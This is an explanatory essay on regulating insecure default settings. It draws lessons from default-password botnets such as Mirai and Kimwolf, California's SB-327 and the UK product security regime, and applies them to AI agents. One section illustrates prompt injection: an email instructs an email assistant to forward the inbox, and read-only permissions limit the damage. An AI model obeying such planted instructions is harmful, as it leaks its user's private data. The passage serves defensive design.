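# Lessons from regulating insecure defaults for AI agent products

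## What a default setting is and how law can reach it

A default is the setting that applies if the user of a product does nothing. A word processor, for example, comes with automatic saving either on or off, and it stays that way unless the user changes it. Most defaults are matters of taste, but some determine whether a stranger on the internet can get into the product. Vendors have sold cameras and routers with a universal default password (one factory password for every unit of a product) and databases that gave access to anyone who connected, leaving buyers to find and change the setting.

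Legislators, litigants and some vendors have since pushed for products that are secure by default, meaning that they come with the protective settings already on, at no extra charge. The same issue now arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. Agents also have default settings, so somebody has to decide what an agent may do when it is first installed.

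### How often people change a default

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an experiment from the early days of the PC. Spool's team asked people to email in their Microsoft Word settings file, received several hundred, and counted the changes across more than 150 options. Fewer than 5% of the senders had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, so about 95% of these people were working without it. Those the team interviewed assumed Microsoft had a reason for this, but it was off only because a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder, zero meant off, and nobody ever supplied the real values.

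This is thin evidence, since it comes from volunteers and a blog post written years later, with no published data. A better-documented study points the other way. In *User Customization of a Word Processor*, Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) followed 101 WordPerfect users for 28 days without telling them that customisation was the subject, then compared their settings with the factory ones. Ninety-two percent had customised something. They had mostly changed visible features that helped with their work, with 77% altering the bar of shortcut buttons and only 4% the menus. But 37% had also changed the interval between automatic backups, usually to make backups more frequent. So people will adjust even a protective setting, at least when it protects their own document.

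People rarely see a router's administrator password, and it does nothing for their work. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people, most of them in mainland China and Hong Kong, and 60.6% said they mostly accept the defaults on new equipment. The paper estimates that 91% of respondents' routers run on default settings. This estimate counts every router except those whose owners configured them and rejected the defaults, and it assumes that technicians leave defaults alone. The 91% describes a general habit and would mislead as a figure for passwords, because in the Chinese-language survey 82 of the 95 people who had configured their own router said they had changed the administrator password. The sample also grew through personal contacts, and the answers were self-reported.

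ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) covers a survey of 3,242 British internet users. In the survey, 47% had changed no router defaults, more than 80% had kept the factory administrator credentials, and 73% did not understand why they would need to change their settings. ISPreview advises caution about the results because British broadband providers mostly supply routers with a random password for each unit. That is a fair objection to the headline, but it also supports regulating defaults, because people who keep a good default have done nothing wrong.

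*A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (Cui and Stolfo, 2010) reports a scan of 3.2 billion internet addresses. A program identified devices from their login pages and tried the publicly known factory password for each model. It gained full control of 540,435 of the 3,912,574 devices it targeted, or 13.81%. Somebody had presumably secured most of the other 86%, but half a million open devices is still plenty for an attacker who wants many devices and doesn't care whose they are. Cui and Stolfo also tracked roughly 102,000 open devices and found that more than 96% were still open after four months.

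Official advice still long relied on owners to change default passwords themselves. *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called it "imperative to change default manufacturer passwords". The evidence above suggests that many people will do so, but that enough will not for the risk to remain.

### Why vendors ship open settings

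A product with security off works as soon as the buyer plugs it in. According to *Smart defaults*, a lesson in a web design training course, many Wi-Fi access points came with security off because makers and internet providers feared support costs and returns if people could not easily get the device running. A training course is weak evidence of what companies were thinking, but the motive is plausible. Carelessness is another cause, as the zeroes in Word's settings file show.

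Vendors know that defaults matter. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* recounts US Justice Department evidence that the share of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that agreed to distribute it as the default, and from 20% to 30% at the others. The providers chose whether to agree, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is very large for a setting that users could change.

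Insecure default settings often harm people who never bought the product. Cui and Stolfo describe psyb0t, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control) that appeared in 2008 and broke into home routers through default passwords. The Mirai botnet later used default passwords to take over cameras and other devices on a far larger scale. Attackers use such networks mainly to flood somebody else's website with traffic until it fails. The hijacked router keeps working, and its owner may never find out.

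Suppose that shipping a camera with an insecure default setting saves the vendor £1 a unit in support calls and returns, but costs third parties an average of £5 a unit in attacks. On 100,000 cameras, the vendor gains £100,000 and third parties lose £500,000, a net loss of £400,000. Neither the vendor nor the buyer has a reason to object, because the vendor saves money and the buyer has a working camera. A rival vendor that ships the safe setting spends an extra £1 a unit without giving the customer a visible benefit.

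The same numbers give the size of the push that would change the vendor's mind. If the push is compensation, the vendor must expect to pay more than a fifth of the harm, since a fifth of £5 is the £1 it saves. If it is a fine, and the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed £10 a unit. Cheaper engineering shrinks the problem from the other end. *Smart defaults* mentions manufacturers that use a number printed on each device as its default Wi-Fi key, which keeps setup easy and makes the safe setting cost the vendor very little. (The number has to be hard to guess. Ye and colleagues note that some routers' default passphrases follow predictable patterns.)

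### Refusing unless told otherwise

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A design that follows this principle, now usually called default-deny, refuses every action unless a rule or the user has allowed it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

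The argument for the principle is that mistakes made under it tend to get noticed. If a designer lists the people who may open a file and forgets one, that person complains and the designer fixes the list. If the designer instead lists the people who may *not* open it and forgets one, nobody complains because ordinary use is unaffected, and the gap stays until an intruder finds it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that in any large system some items will get too little thought, so the safer outcome for a neglected item is no access. Under default-deny, a programmer who filled the access list with zeroes and forgot about it would lock everybody out and quickly hear about it.

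The same paper also describes least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs, so that an accident or error does limited damage. Least privilege applies the whole time a product is working, whereas default-deny covers only the permissions it starts with. A product that starts with no permissions can still end up with far more than it needs if its user grants everything on the first screen.

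Saltzer and Schroeder list ease of use alongside default-deny among their eight principles, because protection works only if people apply it routinely and correctly. They describe the principles as warnings and expressly not as absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a careful review, which may find that the breach is harmless. A statute that made default-deny an absolute rule would therefore go further than they did.

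### What an AI agent does, and what it is allowed to do

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an ordinary program with defined inputs, which might search the web, write a file, send an email or run a command. After the user states a goal, the language model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input text. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a step limit.

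A permission is a right to perform one kind of action on one set of resources. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already separated permission to read from permission to write, and an email assistant shows why the difference matters. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding mentions of an event in recent emails, summarising what happened, and saving the summary to a text file. For this task, the assistant needs permission to search and read the mail and to write one file, but not to send anything.

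Now suppose one of those emails contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. An assistant with permission to send email may forward the inbox, but one with read-only access can't, even if the text has misled the model. Read-only access therefore stops this leak without requiring a better model, though it won't stop every leak. An assistant that can also fetch web pages could still put private text into a web address.

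Agents make least privilege harder, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed job, so the right permissions are unknown until the user states the task. If the user asks it to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and it should reach nothing else in the account. If the user then asks it to summarise the same issue, it needs only to read.

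Default-deny describes a product as the vendor ships it, so an inspector could check it by installing a fresh copy and seeing what the product is able to do. But no factory setting can guarantee least privilege, because that depends on what the user asks for.

The gap between a safe setup and a typical one is already wide. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, can work across a user's files, email, calendar and web accounts. Pirch and colleagues examined it and three similar agents, and concluded that running them securely takes detailed system knowledge and careful configuration. The router surveys suggest that many owners will not have that knowledge or take that care.

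### Four routes to a different default

Tech Policy Press' *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features* sorts existing rules into those that mandate a default and those that make settings easier to change. Making settings easier to change does little for a person who never opens the menu, so this section focuses on the four main ways the default itself comes to change.

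A legislature can ban one specific setting, as California and the UK have done with universal default passwords. Such a ban is easy to check by buying two units and comparing their default passwords. But it is narrow, so a vendor can comply and still leave another default insecure.

A general legal duty to ship products in a secure configuration covers more settings, including ones that no legislator thought of, but it leads to long arguments over what counts as secure. Regulators and technical standards then define what the duty means for a camera or a database. The EU has taken this approach.

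Liability works after the harm, when an injured person or a public authority sues and other vendors take note, so nobody has to foresee the bad setting. But in the camera example, each unit does £5 of damage to strangers who cannot tell whose cameras attacked them. The vendor therefore seems unlikely to expect to pay even the fifth of that damage needed to make liability a deterrent.

Finally, vendors can act voluntarily, alone or through a public pledge. This needs no statute and can be the quickest route, but a vendor that acts alone pays the extra £1 while its rivals do not, and the vendors with the worst defaults have the least reason to sign a pledge.

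A default set by law may not last once the product is in use. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) begins with a major success for defaults, in which US employers enrolled staff in a pension plan unless they opted out. In one study, more than 85% of new hires took part, nearly double the earlier rate. Regulators then tried the same approach with bank overdrafts, barring banks from charging overdraft fees unless the customer had opted in. Willis argues that the banks could undo this default, and calls such defaults "slippery". They fail when a motivated firm opposes them, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Willis (2014) expected a legal default against online tracking to fail in the same way.

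A password ban mostly avoids this problem because a router maker gains little by persuading customers to go back to a weak password. An agent vendor's position is closer to the bank's. An agent can do more with each permission the user grants, people use it all day, and few of them know what access a task requires. A default-deny rule for agents would therefore have to cover how the product asks for permissions as well as its initial settings. A separate difficulty is that users may not read approval prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

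Crediting a law, a lawsuit or a pledge with fixing a default requires evidence of what changed and who made it change. A statute shows what vendors must do, and a vendor's declaration shows what it claims to do, but finding out what the defaults actually are requires testing products on sale or repeating a scan like Cui and Stolfo's. Even then, the results may not show what caused the change. ISPreview remarks that easily guessed universal passwords had stopped being normal on routers some time before British law banned them, so finding no such passwords on British routers today would be little evidence of the ban's effect.

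## Default passwords, the Mirai botnet and California's law

The Mirai botnet began using factory passwords to take over cameras, video recorders and home routers in August 2016. By late October its operators had made some of the best-known American websites unreachable. Two years later, California passed the first US law on the security of connected devices. A narrow rule against one bad default was unusually likely to work here, because the faulty default was obvious and a better one cost very little.

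### How Mirai spread

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the outbreak from Mirai's leaked source code, about 1,000 samples of the malware, and traffic to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Each infected device sent connection requests to random addresses to find machines that accepted connections over Telnet, an old service for controlling a computer remotely with typed commands. When a machine answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. If one worked, the infected device sent the address and login to the attackers' server. A second program then logged in, identified the type of system, and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy shut down the device's remote login services, killed any competing malware, and started searching for more devices to infect.

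With ten guesses per visit, an infected device had about a 16% chance of getting into a device that used one of the 62 pairs, assuming each pair was equally likely to come up. But thousands of infected devices were searching at once, and after 14 visits the chance of at least one success was over 90%.

Many of the passwords were obvious, such as "123456" and "admin". Others look quite strong, such as "7ujMko0vizxv", which Antonakakis and colleagues trace to cameras made by Dahua. Nobody would guess that password, but an attacker who learned it once could try it on any other camera. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

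Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016, after one variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. So factory passwords account for roughly half of the 600,000, and that flaw seems to explain most of the rest.

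Mirai's operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. On 21 September 2016 they hit KrebsOnSecurity, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. They also attacked OVH, a French hosting company. On 21 October they attacked Dyn, which translated web addresses for Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and others, and disrupted access to those sites. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn, such as PlayStation's, and disrupted the other sites by accident. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company, with 616 attacks. Press reports that Mirai seriously damaged internet service across Liberia remain disputed, and Antonakakis and colleagues do not settle the matter.

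On the day of the Krebs attack, 41.5% of the devices infected with Mirai were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and the United States was not among the top ten countries. Yet about half of the victims of Mirai's attacks over the following months were in the United States. An American rule that improved only the devices in American homes would therefore have done little to protect American websites from Mirai.

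### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), known as SB-327, requires manufacturers of connected devices to equip them with a "reasonable security feature or features". These features must suit what the device does and the information it handles, and must be designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorised access. The law covers any physical object sold or offered for sale in California that can connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, and has an internet or Bluetooth address. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020.

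The law is specific only about passwords. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, either of two features counts as reasonable: a preprogrammed password unique to each unit, or a requirement that the user create a new login before first using the device. Either would have stopped Mirai's list from working on most devices. But neither guarantees a good password, because unique passwords can still follow a guessable pattern and a user could choose "123456".

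It is also unclear how much protection the password provision gives a manufacturer, because it applies "subject to all of the requirements" of the general duty. The law could be read as satisfied by a unique password, or as still failing a device that has one but also has another serious security flaw. A later amendment, in force since January 2023 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.91.04*, added a clearer way to comply. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a manufacturer can meet the baseline of a labelling scheme that conforms to criteria from NIST, the US standards institute. The device must carry the label, and the scheme must include third-party testing, inspection or certification.

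California's law treats software much less strictly. Manufacturers have no duty over unaffiliated software that a user chooses to add, and app stores have no duty to check compliance. The law covers only physical objects, so it does not apply to an AI agent that someone downloads onto a laptop. It regulates a device's default settings but leaves owners free to change them, and manufacturers need not stop users from taking full control of their devices, including by replacing the built-in software.

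Only the state Attorney General and local government lawyers can enforce SB-327, so someone who buys an insecure camera cannot sue under it, and neither can the owner of a website that the camera was used to attack. The law also sets no specific penalties, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*.

### What the law achieved

There seems to be no publicly reported enforcement action under SB-327, nearly seven years after it took effect. The California Department of Justice looked at connected televisions in a 2024 sweep that led to a settlement with the streaming service Sling TV, but it did so under the state's privacy act. Government lawyers may have settled matters quietly under SB-327, and a law can work without court cases if companies comply. Still, a manufacturer assessing the risk of breaking the law would find no public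 record of a company being fined or sued under it. If SB-327 changed behaviour, it probably did so because unique passwords are cheap and large companies prefer to obey the law.

The best test of California's law would be to repeat Cui and Stolfo's 2010 scan on products made before and after January 2020. Even a large fall in default passwords would be hard to credit to the law, because manufacturers had other reasons to change. Oregon has a similar law for household devices, as Morrison Foerster's *New California IoT Law Requires Security for Connected Devices* notes. The Federal Trade Commission was suing companies over insecure products, and the UK later banned universal default passwords. Manufacturers had also seen Mirai damage their reputations.

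Mirai shrank to about 100,000 devices by February 2017, almost three years before SB-327 took effect. Telefónica Colombia's network alone lost more than 38,000 infected devices, a fall of 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that some network operators had acted against the infection. Anyone who compared only the infection counts from 2016 and 2020 might have wrongly credited the law with this decline.

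Comparing California with other places doesn't solve the problem either. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued that buyers everywhere benefit when one jurisdiction sets a rule. A company that sells the same router in California, Texas and Brazil has little reason to maintain a second version with a worse password. This is the best answer to the worry that a state law cannot reach devices in Colombia, but it also means the comparison can't isolate the law's effect. Suppose factory passwords worked on 14% of routers in both California and Texas in 2019, and on 7% in both by 2024. Those figures would be the same whether SB-327 caused all of the fall in both states or none of it.

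Schneier's argument also depends on manufacturers wanting to sell in California and worrying about its law. A manufacturer that sells only in Vietnam has no reason to worry about it, and perhaps neither does one that sells to Californians through an online marketplace under a brand name it can easily abandon.

### How newer botnets get in

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Aisuru, one of the largest botnets of 2025, was built on Mirai's leaked code and had infected about 300,000 devices that ran outdated software, factory-default settings or both. It also reports that a test attack in October 2025 reached 29.6 terabits per second, more than 45 times the size of the 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity.

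*The Most Powerful Ever?*, an investigation by the Chinese security company XLab, reports that the Aisuru botnet spread mainly through known software flaws, including three catalogued in 2013. It could also use flaws that had no fix yet. In April 2025, according to an anonymous source whom XLab considers credible, one of Aisuru's operators broke into the server that supplied updates to Totolink routers. A router that fetched its update could then install the malware, whatever its password. Passwords still mattered, though. XLab's *Botnets Never Die*, on an earlier version of Aisuru, lists weak Telnet passwords alongside known flaws as the main routes in, and the 2025 version still had a message type for reporting Telnet scans.

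Masjesu follows a similar pattern. Trellix's *Masjesu Rising* describes it as a DDoS-for-hire service that has operated since early 2023. Like Mirai, it searches random addresses, but it then exploits flaws in devices from manufacturers such as D-Link and Netgear, according to Security Affairs' *Masjesu botnet targets IoT devices while evading high-profile networks*. A unique password would not fix those flaws. ThaiCERT's *Masjesu DDoS Botnet Spreads Across IoT Devices, Prioritizing Stealth and Evasion* (2026) reports that most of the infected devices are in Vietnam.

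The Kimwolf botnet exploited an insecure default other than a password. It infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap boxes for streaming video to a television. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, bought several of the most affected models and found that virtually all came with Android Debug Bridge switched on. The tool is meant for diagnostics in the factory, but on these boxes anyone who can reach it can take full control without a password.

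A home router normally blocks strangers from reaching a television box. Kimwolf's operators got around this by renting access to residential proxy networks, which sell customers the use of other people's home connections. An app or box in the home relays the traffic, often without the household's knowledge. The proxy companies blocked requests to addresses inside home networks, but the attackers set up domain names that pointed to those addresses, and IPIDEA, the largest of the companies, let the requests through. The attackers could then find the television box's open debugging port and install their malware.

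Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's network would accept commands without a login. Many were sold with proxy software already installed. This complicates the comparison with Mirai, because a careless manufacturer can fix a bad default once somebody points it out, but a seller that preloads unwanted software may not want to. IPIDEA blocked the route through its own network in late December 2025, without anyone changing the boxes. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, nevertheless found another variant of Kimwolf in February 2026.

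The largest recent botnet, Kimwolf, gets into devices mostly through open debugging ports rather than factory passwords. ThaiCERT's *New xlabs_v1 Botnet Targets IoT Devices via Exposed ADB Services* describes another that gets in the same way. But IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) covers a botnet that still looks for weak Telnet passwords, which may be factory defaults or ones users chose, and also exploits a router flaw from 2018. It had only about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September 2026. We can't tell from these reports what share of all infections each route accounts for, because security companies write about the botnets they catch and count devices in different ways.

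Police action against botnets does not change the insecure defaults on devices. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department announced in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that it had seized infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. After an earlier operation against a rival botnet, Rapper Bot, Aisuru's operators quickly took over many of the devices Rapper Bot had controlled. A network engineer told KrebsOnSecurity that a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes of being plugged back in.

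### The case against a password ban

Critics of a narrow ban on default passwords can fairly say that later attacks support their view. Antonakakis and colleagues called randomised passwords only "a first step" in 2017 and expected attackers to move on to software flaws. They wanted manufacturers to close network ports by default, limit remote access and provide automatic updates. Closed ports would have helped against Kimwolf, and updates against the older flaws that Aisuru exploited. These are reasons to keep the ban and add further rules. Mirai's original method needed a shared password, and finding a new flaw or breaking into an update server takes more work than trying a list of 62 logins.

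California's general duty went further on paper and drew the opposite complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Internet of Things Security Law* (2018) objected that "reasonable" is vague, so after any serious breach an official could decide with hindsight that a manufacturer had done too little. That vagueness is a real problem for a company that made a defensible choice, such as how long to supply updates, but a much weaker defence for one that sold a device giving full control to anyone who connects.

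The password provision does not address such a box, since the box has no password to make unique and the attack arrives through the local network. The general duty plausibly covers it. A prosecutor would then have to find the manufacturer, and SB-327 excludes companies that only buy a finished device, even if they put their own brand on it. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California Enacts First IoT Security Law in U.S* that exempting buyers of off-the-shelf products made abroad could undermine the law. The Kimwolf boxes fit that description closely. They carry many obscure brand names, and third-party merchants sell them on the websites of Amazon, Walmart and Best Buy.

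## The UK's product security law and what it has changed

Under UK law, a company that puts its own brand on another company's camera counts as the camera's manufacturer. California's SB-327 exempts such companies, so the UK has closed one of the larger gaps in that law. The UK also has a national regulator that can impose heavy fines, and its rules describe in some detail which factory passwords are unacceptable. The rules took effect on 29 April 2024. More than two years later, there seems to be no published measurement of whether passwords on devices sold in Britain have improved, so the case for the law rests mostly on indirect evidence.

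### From a voluntary code to a law

In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security, covering the "internet of things", or everyday objects that connect to a network. The code had 13 guidelines, and the top three concerned default passwords, ways for outsiders to report security flaws, and software updates. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, in June 2020. According to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a research report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the standard's 13 baseline requirements mirror the code. Like the code, the standard was voluntary.

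Few manufacturers had a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published way for outsiders to report security flaws, even though one needs little more than a web page and somebody to read the reports. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.7% of manufacturers had one in 2018 and 21.6% in 2021. The products were often weak too. In a 2022 exercise for the consumer group Which?, described in DSIT's report, ethical hackers broke into dozens of test devices, including a smart doorbell and a baby monitor.

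Ministers gave up on voluntary uptake for this reason. In the UK government's *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product cyber security legislation*, they complained that parts of the industry still used universal default passwords and wrote that "the risk to consumers can no longer be tolerated". Voluntary uptake would also fall short in the earlier camera example, because only the careful vendor bears the extra cost.

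The government introduced its bill in November 2021, and the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act came into force in December 2022. The Act lets ministers specify security requirements, with Parliament's approval, but contains no password rule itself. Ministers used this power in September 2023 to make *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), usually known as the 2023 Regulations. They could add requirements later without a new Act, but so far they have drawn only on the code's top three guidelines. Manufacturers in DSIT's research welcomed this gradual approach.

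### The password test

Once a device is out of its factory default state, each of its passwords must be unique to that unit or set by the user. A unique factory password must not be based on a counter or public information. It must not be derived from an identifier such as a serial number, unless the manufacturer uses a method of encryption or keyed hashing accepted as good industry practice. It also must not be guessable in any other way that falls short of good industry practice. The 2023 Regulations define good industry practice as the care expected of an experienced cryptographer.

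If a manufacturer gave its cameras the passwords "camera0001", "camera0002" and so on, they would meet California's specific password provision because no two units would share a password. But they would fail in the UK, where the Regulations give "password1" and "password2" as an example of a banned counter. Anyone who bought one camera could work out the pattern and would then have at most 10,000 passwords to try on any other. Mirai made ten guesses per visit, so similar malware would get in after at most 1,000 visits.

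A manufacturer can meet the law's password rule by printing a password of ten random lower-case letters on each camera's label. There are about 141 trillion such passwords, and knowing one camera's password doesn't help anyone guess another's. The manufacturer can also generate each password by putting the camera's serial number through a keyed hash, a calculation that nobody can repeat without the manufacturer's secret key. But anyone who stole that key could work out any camera's password from its serial number.

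The test has gaps. Its requirements that passwords be hard to guess cover only factory passwords, so an owner can still choose "123456", as in California. The rule also does not apply in the factory default state, so a manufacturer can apparently still use a shared password to open the setup screen if the owner has to replace it during setup. Like California's password provision, the test does not clearly cover the Kimwolf television boxes, which asked for no password.

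The law's other two requirements make manufacturers publish information. A manufacturer must publish a contact point for reports of security flaws, and say when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must also publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, with an end date, in terms that a reader without technical knowledge can follow. It may later extend this period but not shorten it. The Regulations set no minimum length, so a manufacturer may commit to a very short period as long as it publishes it. These two requirements help buyers and researchers who look for the information, but only the password rule changes a default.

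### Who has to comply, and what a breach can cost

The law covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, from smart plugs to phones. The UK government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, lists exclusions including medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle charge points and most laptops and desktop computers. Ministers also exempted most vehicles in February 2025, mainly because other rules already cover their security.

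The law covers an AI agent that comes installed on a phone, but not one that someone downloads onto a laptop. For the installed agent, the manufacturer's duties would concern its passwords, contact point and update period, not what the agent is allowed to do. Even the password rule exempts API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to identify themselves to online services.

The law places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors (including retailers). A manufacturer that knows, or ought to know, that a product fails a requirement must take all reasonable steps to fix the problem, tell the regulator and the companies that sell the product, and stop sales if necessary. It must also keep records of compliance failures for ten years. Importers and retailers have similar duties, even when the manufacturer caused the failure.

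Each product needs a statement of compliance, the manufacturer's own written declaration that it meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers and importers must keep a copy, which can be digital, for ten years or for the product's update period, whichever is longer. According to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*, nobody independent has to test the product first. This keeps compliance cheap for honest companies, but a false statement may go unnoticed until somebody buys the product and checks.

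The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's national product regulator, enforces the law. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) explains its powers. It can order a company to comply, stop sales, require a recall, or ask a court to order the forfeiture of products. It can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the deadline for payment. It needs to show a breach only on the balance of probabilities and does not have to go through a criminal court. Companies can appeal to a tribunal.

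These penalties could be a strong deterrent, but much depends on whether manufacturers believe that OPSS will catch and fine them. In the earlier example, a vendor saves £100,000 by shipping 100,000 cameras with an insecure default. With a £10 million penalty, it would lose money on average if its chance of being fined exceeded one in a hundred. OPSS sets each penalty according to the harm and the company's culpability, so the actual penalty might be far lower. At £1 million, the chance would have to exceed one in ten.

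### What manufacturers were doing before the law took effect

The only survey on compliance with the password rule seems to be in DSIT's report. Two research firms carried out the survey between November 2023 and April 2024. They identified 394 manufacturers of connected products on the British market, and 33 took part. Seventeen of these (52%) said they already met the password requirement for all their products, while 58% said so for the contact point requirement and 27% for the one on update periods. Most of the others planned to comply, and 85% of the sample thought they were very or quite likely to meet the password rule by the deadline.

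The 52% covers only the manufacturers that answered and should not be read as a figure for the market. The researchers could not find the right contact at many companies, and some they reached were reluctant to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting a breach. Those who answered were therefore probably better prepared than the rest. The true rate would have been 4% if every manufacturer that did not take part had failed the password test, and 96% if every one had passed. The sample also includes companies that said the password rule was not relevant to them, which lowers the 52%.

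The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and judged 32 of them (46%) compliant or somewhat compliant on passwords. This only weakly supports the survey's password result, because a website is a poor guide to the password on a device and "somewhat compliant" is a generous category. The contact-point requirement is much easier to check from outside, and the two methods gave different results on it. In the survey, 19 of 33 manufacturers said they complied, while the researchers found public evidence of compliance for only 24 of the 70 companies. They could not tell whether 34 of the 70 had published an update period.

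The survey is more useful on the law's burden on manufacturers. They generally found the security requirements straightforward, apart from committing to an update period. They complained mostly about the paperwork, the scope (many were unsure about products that connect only through Bluetooth) and the timing. The law applies whenever somebody makes a product available in the UK, so a camera that had sat in a warehouse since 2022 with a shared password became unlawful to sell on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers warned that they might have to scrap such stock. That is a real cost, but exempting old stock would have allowed insecure cameras to be sold until it ran out.

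### What the regulator has done

OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes a year of market surveillance (checks on products already on sale). OPSS staff bought products such as smart locks, thermostats, plugs and children's devices and assessed them against the three requirements. They completed over 100 product assessments, checked more than 200 manufacturers' disclosure policies, and ran an advice programme for businesses. OPSS says it focused that year on embedding the new rules, supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement".

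It also says that this work established a clearer baseline of compliance across the market, but its account of the year leaves out that baseline, including how many of the products had a bad password and how many failed at all. OPSS does publish such figures in other areas. The same report gives 340 faults among 3,474 labels at fuel pumps and other refuelling points, and an initial failure rate of 100% on one kind of paperwork among 28 glass manufacturers. An equivalent figure for passwords would be the most direct evidence yet on whether the law works, and OPSS may already have the data to calculate one.

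The regulator, OPSS, has a policy of publishing every formal notice and penalty under this law. Its four half-yearly enforcement lists from April 2024 to March 2026 contain none. The list for April to September 2024 covers wood-burning stoves and mislabelled car batteries. The list for October 2024 to March 2025 adds toughened glass, water balloons and a yacht builder's timber imports, and most of the actions in the list for April to September 2025 concern glass and plywood. The closest thing to a connected product is an Ethernet cable in the list for October 2025 to March 2026. OPSS banned its supply because it performed worse in a fire test than the manufacturer had declared.

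OPSS sometimes adds actions to a list late, and these lists end in March 2026. The regulator also usually tries advice before it serves a notice, and the annual report mentions "corrective action" where it found failures, so some companies have presumably fixed products without publicity. Formal cases can also be slow. The yacht builder, Sunseeker, was sentenced in November 2024 over imports that began in April 2021. Still, a manufacturer estimating its risk of the £10 million fine would find no published fines from the law's first 23 months.

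### Disclosure policies before and after the law

The longest record of manufacturers' behaviour is an annual count of disclosure policies that the security company Copper Horse has produced since 2018. Its researchers list the manufacturers of best-selling connected products at retailers around the world, then look for a policy on each manufacturer's website. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 21.6% in 2021 to 27.1% in 2022, fell to 24.0% in 2023, then rose to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% (199 of 491) in 2025.

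The dip in 2023 came from a change in the sample. Neve and Rogers (2024) explain in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that the list grew from 332 manufacturers to 446 that year, while the number with a policy rose from 90 to 107. Newcomers also held down the 2025 figure, because only 16 of the 68 manufacturers that joined the list had a policy. Without them, the share would have been 43% (183 of 423).

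The biggest yearly rise came in 2024, the year the UK law took effect. Copper Horse also counts the manufacturers that both have a policy and give some timescale for their response, a stricter test based on the UK requirement. That count rose from 42 in 2023 to 97 in 2024 and 136 in 2025, which makes the link to the law more convincing. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies that refer directly to the law. It seems likely that the law persuaded at least some manufacturers to write a policy.

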